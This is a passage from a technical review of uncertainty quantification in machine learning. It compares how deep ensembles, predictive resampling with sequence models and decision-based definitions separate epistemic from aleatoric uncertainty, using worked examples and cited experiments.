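where $f(x)$ is the true mean and $\sigma^2(x)$ the true noise variance. Unlike in Acharya and colleagues' double counting, all the members here are wrong in the same direction, so the error appears only as noise.

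The wrong label matters even more in a simulated trajectory, because sampling redraws the noise at every step. The same one-step error can make a long forecast either overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the outcomes above are the steps of a random walk with no average drift. If the two inputs match throughout a 100-step forecast, the true process rises by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The model's trajectories centre on zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$, so the outcome lies about nine of the model's standard deviations from its mean. If the inputs instead match on every second step, the shifts cancel, and the model's spread is more than twice as wide as it should be.

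The missing 4 units may not end up in the noise estimate. If a forecaster fixed the noise variance at 1, the total would also be 1 and would leave out the error. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind-power forecasting, adds a third term to the variance split for this kind of shortfall but says the term is difficult to quantify in practice.

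*ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) tested the effect on a model of thrombin generation, part of blood clotting. It changed six of the model's rate constants by 30% before generating the data, then fitted an ensemble of parameter settings that kept the original constants. The average forecasts came within 4–6% of the true trajectories, but the 95% intervals contained the true value at only 31–48% of time points.

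In a real system it is harder to tell how much of the error comes from misspecification. When Singh replaced robot models that shared most of their network with five separately trained ones, the squared error at the first step fell from 7.6 to 2.6 times what the spread implied. Sharing the network therefore explains part of why the spread was too small. Misspecification may explain some of the rest, but Singh notes that no spread across members can estimate it. The comparison also used only four test trajectories.

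Disagreement can also fade during a simulation. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used by Dreamer, a method that learns control from images. This model simulates the future in a compressed internal state. They trained five additional networks to predict the next internal state and measured how much the networks disagreed along 50-step simulations of four tasks.

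When a simulation began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement between the five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starting states, while the error in the simulated body's position kept growing. The simulations had drifted towards states that were common in training, where the networks agreed about the next step, but the real system would not have been in those states. The model also overestimated the rewards. A rule that stops a simulation when the networks disagree would let these simulations continue.

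### Simulations with a known answer

To check how much an ensemble misses, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial process that they could sample as often as they liked:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4.$$

At low $x$ the curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise, so nearly all the uncertainty there should be epistemic. At high $x$ the curve is smooth and the data are noisy. The experiment used 20 datasets, with 10 networks trained on each from different seeds. The variance across all 200 networks was a benchmark for the combined effect of training randomness and data variability.

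| Average over test points | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark variance | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Variance reported by deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance reported by bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Deep ensemble's deviation from the true curve | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Deep ensemble's error in the noise standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.122 |

The variance between the deep ensemble's members was about a sixth of the benchmark variance with 100 training points and less than a third with 500. The ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was also larger than the standard deviation between its members, which was about 0.08 (a variance of 0.007).

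The noise estimate was most clearly distorted at low $x$. Regularisation kept the networks from fitting the rapid oscillations, so their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty included the resulting errors and were high where there was almost no noise. The networks also made similar predictions, so their epistemic estimate was low. With more data the ensemble became more confident, but the noise estimate in this region remained too high.

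Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble captures only training randomness, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole shortfall. They also report that training randomness exceeded data variability at almost every point. If that was true with 100 training points, an ensemble that fully captured training randomness should have produced a variance of about 0.02 or more. The bootstrap result is also disappointing, since resampling works well in the random walk. The researchers note that a bootstrap can only reuse the observations it has and is approximate in small samples.

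They repeated the comparison with New York taxi journeys, predicting the log of each journey's duration. This time they couldn't generate new datasets, so they divided 1.2 million records into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The benchmark variance was 0.0129, of which training randomness accounted for 0.0096. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083, which fits their explanation much better. The ensemble's estimate was too low for about 80% of test journeys according to the paper's text, though a figure caption implies about 70%.

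The taxi data support the claim about noise less strongly. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, almost identical to the benchmark of 0.1218, but the gap was larger where the predictions were worse. The benchmark also came from five networks trained on all the records, so any pattern those networks missed would count as noise in both figures.

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking systematic error separately and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. Treating the estimates as lower bounds is reasonable for deep ensembles like the ones they tested, but not in general. In their simulation with 100 training points, two approximate Bayesian methods gave variances of 2.1 and 4.2, compared with a benchmark of 0.041. Young's linear models can also overstate epistemic uncertainty by any amount if their starting weights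 are large enough.

### Making members differ on purpose

A defender of ensembles can reply that these failures come from too little variety among the members. Training members on different data would reveal data variability, and giving them different architectures would expose some misspecification. Huang and colleagues also regard misspecification as usually negligible for very large networks, which can approximate almost any function. Jiménez and colleagues accept this in principle, but their simulation shows that regularised networks can miss a pattern they are able to represent.

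In the example with two inputs, adding a second architecture would help only partly. Suppose half the members can represent the pattern and half cannot. When the inputs match, half predict a shift of 2 with a noise variance of 1, and half predict no shift with a noise variance of 5. The variance between members is 1 instead of zero, which is a useful warning. But the average noise variance is still 3, and the disagreement depends on how many members of each kind the builder included. Comparing the two kinds on held-out data would be more informative because it would show which half is wrong.

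Different priors can help in a similar way. In Young's linear models, the disagreement is correct when the starting weights have the same scale as the true ones ($\alpha = \tau$), but the builder has to know that scale and the model class still has to be right. Rescaling the two uncertainties separately, as *JUCAL* (2026) does for classifiers, can correct their size, but disagreement that is zero stays zero when multiplied.

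Training methods meant to make networks differ do not always work. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* compared four methods by how much the networks' internal representations of patients differed. Using different random seeds alone scored 0.042, and adding a penalty for similar representations scored 0.041, so the penalty did not increase the difference. Randomly hiding input variables during training scored 0.035, and bootstrapping scored highest, at 0.082. These scores do not measure how much epistemic uncertainty each method captures, because networks can represent patients differently and still make the same forecast.

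Another approach is to look for all the models that fit the data almost equally well, called a Rashomon set. *REALITrees* (2026) lists all such decision trees instead of using random resampling to find them. This addresses the problem that five random members may miss a plausible alternative. But as *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out, the models in a Rashomon set are not guaranteed to make different predictions. Many trees with different structures make identical predictions. The set also contains only models from the chosen class.

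*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) presents CreDRO, a method that trains ensemble members under different assumptions about future data. Each member trains on a different fraction of every batch, made up of the hardest examples, which are those with the highest loss. With five members and batches of 128, the members train on the hardest 64, 80, 96 and 112 examples and on all 128, respectively. Training on only the hardest examples prepares a member for future data in which such cases are more common. CreDRO then takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, and measures how much the entropy could vary within those ranges.

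Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether uncertainty was higher for images from other collections. On images from the related CIFAR-100 collection, a deep ensemble scored 90.6% and CreDRO scored 92.5%, where 50% is chance. An existing method that varies only the seeds but measures disagreement through similar probability ranges scored 91.6%, so about half of CreDRO's improvement may come from how it measures disagreement rather than from its new training.

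CreDRO was also more accurate than a deep ensemble on tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those used in training. Accuracy was measured after setting aside the images with the highest uncertainty.

The builder chooses the size of the assumed shift, but the choice hardly affects the results. With five members, raising the smallest fraction from 50% to 90% left the CIFAR-100 score at 91.4%. However, these tests check only whether unfamiliar images rank above familiar ones, not whether the amount of disagreement matches the size of any real shift. Every member still learns from the examples already collected, so CreDRO cannot prepare its members for conditions unlike any of those examples.

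## The view that one sequence model can carry both kinds of uncertainty

The methods described so far need several models to show ignorance, because they assume that every trajectory of a single model follows the same fixed rules. But a sequence model predicts each item from the whole history so far, including items it has just generated. Its forecasts can therefore change during a trajectory, just as they would if real data came in.

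The toy model of wet and dry days gave rain a 70% chance after a wet day, so the chance of three more wet days in a row was 0.343. Suppose the 70% comes from a record of only ten wet days, and that rain followed seven of them. A model that keeps counting starts with a forecast of 7/10. If the first simulated day is wet, it adds that day to the record and forecasts 8/11 for the next, then 9/12 for the one after. The chance of three wet days is now

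$$\tfrac{7}{10}\times\tfrac{8}{11}\times\tfrac{9}{12} \approx 0.382.$$

The result is higher because the true chance of rain may be above or below 70%, and long wet spells are much more common if it is above. A Bayesian calculation that averages over the possible chances, with a prior that adds nothing to the counts, also gives exactly 0.382. When rain followed 700 of 1,000 recorded wet days, the same model gives 0.3434, because that many records leave little uncertainty about the true chance. The single model reproduces the effect of not knowing the true chance by treating its own simulated days as evidence.

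### Uncertainty about data that nobody has seen yet

Fong, Holmes and Walker argue in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. Someone who had seen what followed every wet day, past and future, could count how often rain followed and have no doubt about the rate. Doubt about the rate is therefore the same as doubt about the days still to come. Ye and Namkoong apply this idea to modern sequence models in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024). They call their main observation tautological and credit it to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who worked it out in the 1930s.

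De Finetti started from the judgement that a sequence is *exchangeable*, meaning that a series of outcomes has the same probability in any order. Under the counting model, the days that follow wet days are exchangeable. For example, rain and then no rain has probability 7/10 × 3/11, and no rain and then rain has the same probability, 3/10 × 7/11.

Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. If the forecaster treated them as independent, one outcome would not affect the forecast for the next. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that this would mean learning nothing from data. Their example is an urn with an unknown mix of white and coloured balls, from which someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. One draw has no physical influence on the next, but a white ball is evidence that the urn holds many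 white balls, so it should raise the forecast probability that the next ball is white. Exchangeability describes the forecaster's information about the urn, whose mix stays fixed.

De Finetti's theorem says that anyone whose forecasts for an endless sequence are exchangeable is forecasting as if there were a hidden parameter $\theta$ with a prior $\pi$, and as if the outcomes were independent once $\theta$ is known:

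$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t\mid\theta)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, $\theta$ is the long-run frequency. The counting model has no parameter for the true chance of rain, but its trajectories behave as if it had one. The forecast in each trajectory settles at a long-run rate, and across trajectories these rates have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14.

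Most time series are not exchangeable. Monday's weather affects Tuesday's, and a random walk's position depends on its previous position. But the steps of the walk are exchangeable, and so are the outcomes that follow wet days in the toy model. Fortini and Petrone review versions of the theorem for such cases, including processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

The mathematician Joseph Doob supplied the link to simulation in 1949. The usual Bayesian forecast for the next observation averages over all possible models, weighted by the posterior. Suppose a forecaster draws an observation from this average, updates the posterior as if the draw were real, and repeats this indefinitely. The parameter estimate settles on a value that differs between runs. Doob's result implies that these values follow the posterior given the real data. Fong and colleagues illustrate this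 with ten observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The exact posterior had a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11, and after 1,000 simulated observations per run, the final estimates had almost the same distribution.

### Predictive resampling

Doob's result begins with a prior and a model. Fong and colleagues begin with the forecasting rule and accept whatever distribution it leads to. They call the procedure *predictive resampling*:

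1. Fit a distribution for the next observation to the $n$ real observations.
2. Draw an observation from it.
3. Update the distribution as if the draw were real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the dataset has $N$ observations, with $N$ much larger than $n$.
5. Compute the quantity of interest from the completed dataset.
6. Return to the real data and repeat the whole process, once for each value wanted.

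The values from step 5 are draws from what the paper calls a martingale posterior. The quantity can be a mean, a median or anything else that a complete dataset would determine, and nobody has to specify a prior for it.

Without step 3, the procedure is very close to the ordinary bootstrap. If the distribution in step 1 gives each observed value the same probability, the ordinary bootstrap draws $n$ values from the list of observed values without changing it, which simulates other datasets the forecaster might have collected. The "Bayesian bootstrap" simulates how the dataset at hand might continue. It adds each drawn value to the list, so a value that has come up once is more likely to come up again, and it keeps drawing far beyond $n$ values. For the average of the data, the ordinary bootstrap gives a variance of $s^2/n$ and the Bayesian bootstrap gives nearly the same, $s^2/(n+1)$, where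 $s^2$ is the variance of the observed values.

Not every forecasting rule works. Fong and colleagues require that, averaged over the possible draws, the updated forecast equals the current one. If $P_i(y)$ is the forecast probability that the next value is at most $y$, after $i$ observations, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{i+1}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_i\big] = P_i(y).$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The counting model has the property because its forecast goes to 8/11 with probability 0.7 and to 7/11 with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.7.

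The condition prevents the simulation from creating information. Suppose a model overreacts to rain and raises its forecast to 0.8 after a wet day, but still lowers it to 7/11 after a dry one. Its average forecast after one simulated day is then 0.75, five percentage points higher than before, although no real observation has arrived. Over many steps, such increases could lead the model to forecast a wet climate. The condition also guarantees, by another of Doob's theorems, that the forecasts settle. Otherwise, the result of step 5 might depend on where the simulation stopped.

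The procedure does not need an exact martingale. *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition, which allows the expected change in the forecast to be nonzero at each step as long as these expected changes add up to a finite total. The limit then exists but may be biased. *TabMGP* (2025) also describes the martingale property as sufficient but not necessary. Whether trained transformers and language models come close enough to it has to be tested experimentally.

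Battaglia and colleagues also provide evidence that good one-step forecasts can yield a more accurate posterior than the approximation that produced them. They used a quick-to-compute approximation that ignores correlations between parameters and so tends to understate uncertainty. In a test case with a known answer, a gap between this approximation and the true posterior remained however much data they assumed. When they ran predictive resampling with the approximation's own forecasts, refitting it after each simulated observation, the gap shrank towards zero in proportion to $1/n^2$.

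### The random walk without an ensemble

The random walk with an unknown drift allows an exact comparison with an ensemble. As before, the noise has a variance of 1, and the average of the first $m$ steps estimates the drift with an error variance of $1/m$. The forecast for the next step is therefore a bell curve centred on the average, with a variance of $1 + 1/m$: 1 for the noise and $1/m$ for doubt about the drift. (Fong and colleagues' example has $1/(m+1)$ in place of $1/m$ because its prior counts as one extra observation.)

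Now let the sampler re-estimate the drift after every simulated step. If a step differs from its forecast by $e$, the average moves by $e/(m+1)$. Since $e$ has a variance of $(m+1)/m$, the variance of that move is

$$\frac{1}{(m+1)^2}\cdot\frac{m+1}{m} = \frac{1}{m(m+1)} = \frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

The moves are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and nearly all the terms in the sum cancel. After $n$ real steps and $T$ simulated ones, the variance of the drift estimate across trajectories is $1/n - 1/(n+T)$. As $T$ grows, this approaches $1/n$, the variance a full posterior would give.

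The total rise over the $T$ simulated steps is $(n+T)$ times the new average minus $n$ times the old one. The old average is the same in every trajectory, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_T) = (n+T)^2\left(\frac1n-\frac1{n+T}\right) = T+\frac{T^2}{n}.$$

This is the same total that a large ensemble gives when each trajectory keeps its member.

Most of this comes from changes in the drift estimate during sampling, as a comparison of four samplers shows. The extra $1/m$ in the variance of each step contributes very little.

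| Sampler, with 100 recorded steps | Total variance, T = 10 | Total variance, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed drift, step variance 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Fixed drift, step variance 1 + 1/100 | 10.1 | 101 |
| Drift re-estimated, step variance 1 | 10.9 | 198.5 |
| Drift re-estimated, step variance 1 + 1/m | 11 | 200 |

When the sampler re-estimates the drift, a high simulated step raises the forecast for all later steps, so the trajectories spread apart. With a fixed drift and a widened step, the sampler treats uncertainty about the drift as new noise at each step. An ensemble gives the same total, 101, if each trajectory redraws its member at every step.

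A neural network with frozen weights and a short input window corresponds to the first two rows. Training on the one record stores a single drift in the weights. Simulated steps cannot change the weights, and an input window that covers only the latest position contains no evidence about the drift. The spread therefore lacks the $T^2/n$ term, however many trajectories the forecaster runs. PETS, Chua and colleagues' robot controller, uses networks of this kind, which predict the next state from the current state and action. For such models the conventional reading is right, and the estimate of ignorance has to come from an ensemble.

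A longer window would not be enough by itself. The drift never changes within one record, so training on that record doesn't teach the network to infer it from the input. The network has to train on many walks with different drifts to learn to estimate the drift from past steps. Even then, the window can be too short. If the network used only the last ten steps, its estimate would depend entirely on simulated steps after the tenth draw and would wander without settling.

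### Reading the two parts off one model

In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) use two coins to explain the separation of noise from ignorance. Coin A is fair. Coin B always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. The forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins, so it doesn't distinguish them. Over 100 simulated tosses, every trajectory for coin A has roughly half heads, while half the trajectories for coin B are all heads and the rest are all tails.

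The difference matters for any forecast that covers more than one step. For ten tosses of coin B, an autoregressive forecast gives "all heads" a probability of 1/2, while multiplying ten copies of the one-step forecast gives 1/1,024. Mittal and colleagues prove that the average loss from multiplying one-step forecasts is the mutual information between each outcome and the simulated or real outcomes before it. For coin B, that is one bit for every toss after the first.

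To separate the two parts, a forecaster computes the average of each trajectory's steps and the scatter of the steps around that average. Scatter within a trajectory reflects noise. Differences between the averages reflect epistemic uncertainty, provided the trajectories are long enough. In the random walk, the scatter has a variance of 1 and the averages have a variance of

$$\frac1n+\frac1T,$$

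where $1/T$ is noise that has not yet averaged out. With 100 real steps and 100 simulated ones, half of the apparent ignorance is leftover noise. With 10,000 simulated steps, the figure is 0.0101, close to the correct 0.01. The forecaster can also estimate the leftover noise from the scatter and subtract it, as with an ensemble's member means.

The same interpretation recovers what the ensemble missed in Young's example, where a hidden coin toss set the chance of an event to 10% or 90%. Suppose the toss governs a whole series of events and the network has learned to predict each event from the earlier ones. Its forecast for the second event rises to 82% if the first event happens and falls to 18% if it doesn't. About half of the sampled trajectories end up with a long-run rate near 10%, and the rest with a rate near 90%.

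Mittal and colleagues tested whether long simulations help in practice, using transformers trained on artificial data. In one task, the program chose 100 times between two options with unknown average rewards. Regret, the shortfall compared with always taking the best option, was up to 60% lower when the program chose by simulated long-run averages than when it chose by a single simulated reward. In another task, the program decided which data points to have labelled, and with long simulations it needed nearly ten times fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. In both tasks, the training and test problems came from the same source, which is the most favourable case.

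### Filling in missing outcomes to make decisions

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the endless sequence with a finite list of outcomes $Y_1,\dots,Y_T$. The quantity of interest is one that the full list determines, such as the share of $T$ readers who would click on a news article. After $t$ readers, only the remaining $T-t$ outcomes are unknown. A sequence model generates them one at a time, each conditional on all the real and simulated outcomes before it, and the completed list gives one value for the share.

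Their first lemma is that this value is a valid posterior sample, meaning that, given the data so far, it has the same distribution as the true share. The proof uses only the chain rule of probability, so the outcomes need not be exchangeable and no hidden parameter need exist. But the lemma assumes that the model has the correct joint distribution of the outcomes. A model could forecast the next click perfectly and still fail this condition, for example by treating coin B as coin A.

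Cai and colleagues mainly use the lemma for Thompson sampling, a decision rule that picks each option with the probability that it is best. For news articles, their method keeps a table with a row for every article and a column for every reader. It fills in the missing cells with simulated responses, finds the article with the highest average and shows it to the next reader. It then records the real response, discards the simulated ones and repeats the process. The simulated averages vary widely for articles with little real data, so these articles sometimes have the highest average and are shown. As real clicks accumulate, the averages vary less and the method shows the best article more often.

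With a correct model, $K$ options, $T$ rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is at most $\sqrt{K\ln K/(2T)}$. For ten options and 1,000 rounds, that is 0.107. With an imperfect model the bound grows by

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)},$$

where $\ell(\hat p)$ is the model's expected log-loss on a full sequence of outcomes for one option and $\ell(p^*)$ is the loss of the true distribution. The useful part of this result is that ordinary training on past data reduces the very quantity that limits the damage. The requirement is strict, though. With ten options, an excess loss of 0.002 nats over a whole sequence already adds 0.1 to the bound. A developer can measure the first loss on held-out data but usually does not know the second.

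The added term does not shrink as the rounds go by, and Cai and colleagues show with an example that this effect is real. A safe option pays off 50% of the time. A risky one pays off either 75% or 25% of the time, with equal probability, but the model gives the 75% rate a probability of only $1/T^2$. With $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, the chance that the method ever tries a given risky option is at most about 1 in 1,000. The method therefore almost never collects the data that would correct the model, and it loses 0.25 per round whenever the risky option's true rate is 75%. In passive forecasting, by contrast, the influence of a bad prior typically fades as observations come in.

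The experiments had two settings, each with ten options and 500 runs. In the first, Cai and colleagues generated the click rates, so they could compare their method with Thompson sampling based on the true prior. With a flexible network trained on 2,500 past options, their method had almost as little regret. The second setting used about 11,000 articles from a Microsoft news dataset. A small language model processed the headlines, and the researchers rescaled the click rates to centre on 50%. Their method had the lowest regret when it used the headlines, but it had only a modest advantage over a version of Thompson sampling that ignored headlines and past articles.

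They also checked coverage on 2,280 articles held out from training. Before observing any clicks, they simulated clicks for each article and formed an interval for its click rate. All versions of their method achieved the intended coverage without adjustment. An ensemble of 50 networks that predicted the click rate from the headline had extremely poor coverage.

Cai and colleagues attribute this result to the ensemble measuring a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose articles with a certain kind of headline have click rates spread evenly between 30% and 70%. With thousands of training articles, every member can learn that the average is 50%, so their predictions agree and the ensemble's interval is narrow. But most individual articles have rates well away from 50%. A model trained on sequences of clicks learns that early clicks predict later ones, so its trajectories spread over the whole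 range. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ensembles, since the 50 networks shared one frozen language model and differed only in their final layers. A variant that added a fixed random network to each member achieved roughly correct coverage after tuning.

Two shortcuts with the same trained sequence model explored poorly because of how they sampled rewards. Drawing a single reward for each option and choosing the option with the highest one led to endless exploration, because the noise in one reward never goes away. Drawing 500 rewards for each option without feeding them back into the model removed the noise, but it also removed the ignorance. The averages all came out close to the model's current best guess, so the method explored too little. Only full autoregressive sampling averages out the noise while keeping the ignorance.

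*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choices that depend on the individual reader. At each decision, the program fills in the missing outcomes, fits a decision policy to the completed dataset and follows that policy for the current reader. As before, the sequence model affects the regret bound only through its prediction loss on past data.

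### What one model's trajectories leave out

A sequence model's trajectories express uncertainty only over the kinds of task it has trained on, so the range of training tasks acts as its prior. Suppose a network has learned perfectly from random walks with drifts spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and then receives 100 steps from a walk with a drift of 2. The long-run drifts of its trajectories would cluster just below 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.007, when the correct answer is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its forecasts would be more confident than usual because the data are so far outside the training range.

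Errors in the assumed noise also cause trouble, because the simulated noise makes the trajectories diverge. If the steps of a walk have a variance of 4 and the sampler assumes 1, the simulated drifts have a variance of 0.01 after 100 steps instead of the correct 0.04. A 95% interval would then contain the true drift only about 67% of the time. Fong and colleagues left the effect of misspecification as an open question. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) reports that even mild misspecification leads to poor uncertainty estimates. It proposes bagging, which combines predictive resampling with resampled versions of the real data and requires no extra simulation. Bagging helps in the random walk because the resampled data have the real scatter, whatever the model assumes about it.

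Sampling one sequence model leaves out uncertainty about its trained weights. Developers train *prior-data fitted networks*, a common type of sequence model for tables of data, on many simulated datasets. They then fix the weights, and a new dataset enters only as input. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) uses simulated observations to separate the two uncertainties in such a network's one-step forecast. But the simulated observations pass through the same weights as the real ones. A network from another training run might produce a wider or narrower set of simulated trajectories, and a reader could not tell this from the first network's trajectories. Training several sequence models would expose some of this uncertainty, subject to the usual limits of an ensemble.

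*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses two approximate Bayesian methods to estimate uncertainty about the weights directly. The network has to infer a hidden rule from examples in its input. As the number of examples increased, the part of the uncertainty due to the weights first rose and then fell sharply. The remainder, which the paper labels aleatoric, fell steadily. Pure noise would not fall with more examples, so the remainder must include uncertainty about the hidden rule, which Fong and colleagues would count as epistemic.

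## The view that the line depends on the model and the decision

The same uncertainty can be noise to one forecaster and ignorance to another, depending on what each can do about it. For example, someone shuffles a deck of cards and lays the top card face down. The card's colour is already fixed, but nobody has seen it. A forecaster who has to bet without looking can only give red a probability of 50%, as for a coin toss, and a record of earlier shuffles won't help, so the colour is noise to this forecaster. Another forecaster, who may lift the card, also starts from 50% but can remove all the uncertainty by looking, so to this one it is ignorance.

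If this view is right, the spread of one model's trajectories and the disagreement between ensemble members can each mean different things, depending on what information the model receives, what information someone could still collect, and what the forecast is for.

The least disputed part of this view is that the line depends on the model's inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic information and random only relative to models that leave those details out. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a modelling decision about where to stop refining. Measuring an extra feature can therefore reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* notes. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), two classes overlap when plotted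 by one feature and separate when a second is added. The second feature reduces the noise but increases the ignorance, because the data then leave more of the space empty. Refinement may have a limit, since *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out that some randomness is built into fundamental physical theory.

### Which data the forecaster can collect

The face-down card resembles a construction that Young uses in a proof. A forecaster wants to predict the label at site B, which is determined by a hidden fair coin toss. All the training data come from site A, where every label is an unrelated coin toss. The whole bit of uncertainty about B's label is counted as epistemic under the mutual information measure, because knowing the hidden toss would reveal the label. A single observation at B removes this uncertainty, but no amount of data from A reduces it.

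This contradicts the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a particular way of collecting data. The problem remains if only a little of the training data comes from B. When one example in a thousand does, 100 examples still leave about 0.90 bits of uncertainty on average.

New data can move uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose two fair coins have landed out of sight, and a forecaster wants to predict how the second one landed. If the first coin is treated as the unknown feature of the process, the forecaster's one bit of uncertainty about the second is aleatoric, because knowing the first would not reduce it. A sensor then reports whether the coins match. The forecaster still has one bit of uncertainty about the second coin, but it now counts as epistemic, because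 knowing the first would remove it.

### Starting from the decision

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, argues that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025, first released in December 2024), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues attribute such contradictions to researchers using two terms for more than two quantities. Researchers mix up the uncertainty in a model's forecast, the scatter in the data, the model's accuracy and the effect of further data. The paper proposes starting from a decision instead.

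Let $z$ be the unknown outcome, $p$ the forecast and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $z$. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action:

$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\ell(a,z)].$$

If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave the outcome, $h$ is the entropy. The variance and entropy splits therefore apply to different decisions, and neither is correct for every decision.

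The reducible part is the expected fall in $h$ as data accumulate without limit:

$$\text{reducible} = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big],$$

where $p_n$ is the forecast after $n$ observations. It depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. With the face-down card, suppose a wrong guess costs 1 and a peek reveals only the colour. Someone guessing the colour has an uncertainty of 1/2, and the peek removes all of it. Someone guessing the suit has an uncertainty of 3/4, and the same peek reduces it to 1/2, so a third of it is reducible.

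Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic number of new observations would reduce uncertainty. The forecaster usually has to simulate those observations with the current model, so a poor model will produce poor simulated data. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that this approach is closely connected to Fong and colleagues' martingale posteriors.

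That is their main objection to treating mutual information as a measurement of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The forecast for the next toss is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy across the possible biases is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. If the coin is fair, the entropy of the forecast will still be 1 bit after endless tosses. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, the entropy will fall by 0.92 bits. The mutual information is 0.28 bits in both cases. It is the correct average reduction in entropy across the biases the forecaster considers possible, but it can be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

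Bickford Smith and colleagues found such errors even in simulations with simple models that were certain to recover the true process given enough data. The errors shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000.

Mutual information still works well for choosing which data to collect, as Depeweg and colleagues had found. In the experiments Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, it led to better choices than total entropy, although total entropy was usually closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information is better at estimating how much can be learned about the model's parameters from the next observation, which matters more when choosing a few points at a time. Its success in choosing data is therefore weak evidence that it measures everything a forecaster could eventually learn.

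### Using one member or the average

Even with the loss fixed, what disagreement means can depend on how someone plans to use the ensemble's members. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, compare a forecaster who will use one member with another who will use the members' average. They evaluate both by *subjective risk*. To compute it, they draw outcomes from the model's forecast and score the true distribution as if it were the prediction. This penalises a model for giving weight to outcomes that rarely happen.

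Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.1, and the two members give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With log-loss, the risk in bits is as follows.

| Forecaster's plan | Mismatch between average and truth | Disagreement | Entropy of the forecast used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one member, picked at random | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Use the average of both | 0.74 | none | 1.00 | 1.74 |

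A forecaster who will pick one member of the ensemble does not know which forecast will be used, so the 0.53 bits appear as a separate epistemic term. Averaging the members instead gives a single forecast of 50%. Its entropy is 1 bit, all of which researchers conventionally label aleatoric, including the 0.53 bits.

Alamri and colleagues add a third reading, in which disagreement is useful diversity. When they expand the ensemble average's risk over many possible training sets, disagreement between members is subtracted from their individual errors. But the entropy term in the same equation adds the disagreement back, so more diversity leaves the total unchanged if the members' own errors and entropies stay the same.

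They also exclude the 0.74 bits of mismatch from uncertainty and treat it as a check against reality. Jiménez and colleagues count the corresponding systematic error as epistemic, so their complaint that ensembles miss part of the epistemic uncertainty is partly a disagreement about what to call epistemic.

The example shows that a term's mathematical form does not determine its label. The choice of forecast does not determine it either, because someone who uses the average and can also pay for another month of observations still needs to know how much the members' forecasts differ.

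### Ensembles of ensembles

If an average counts as one model, we can train several ensembles and compare their averages. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that this comparison becomes less informative as the ensembles grow.

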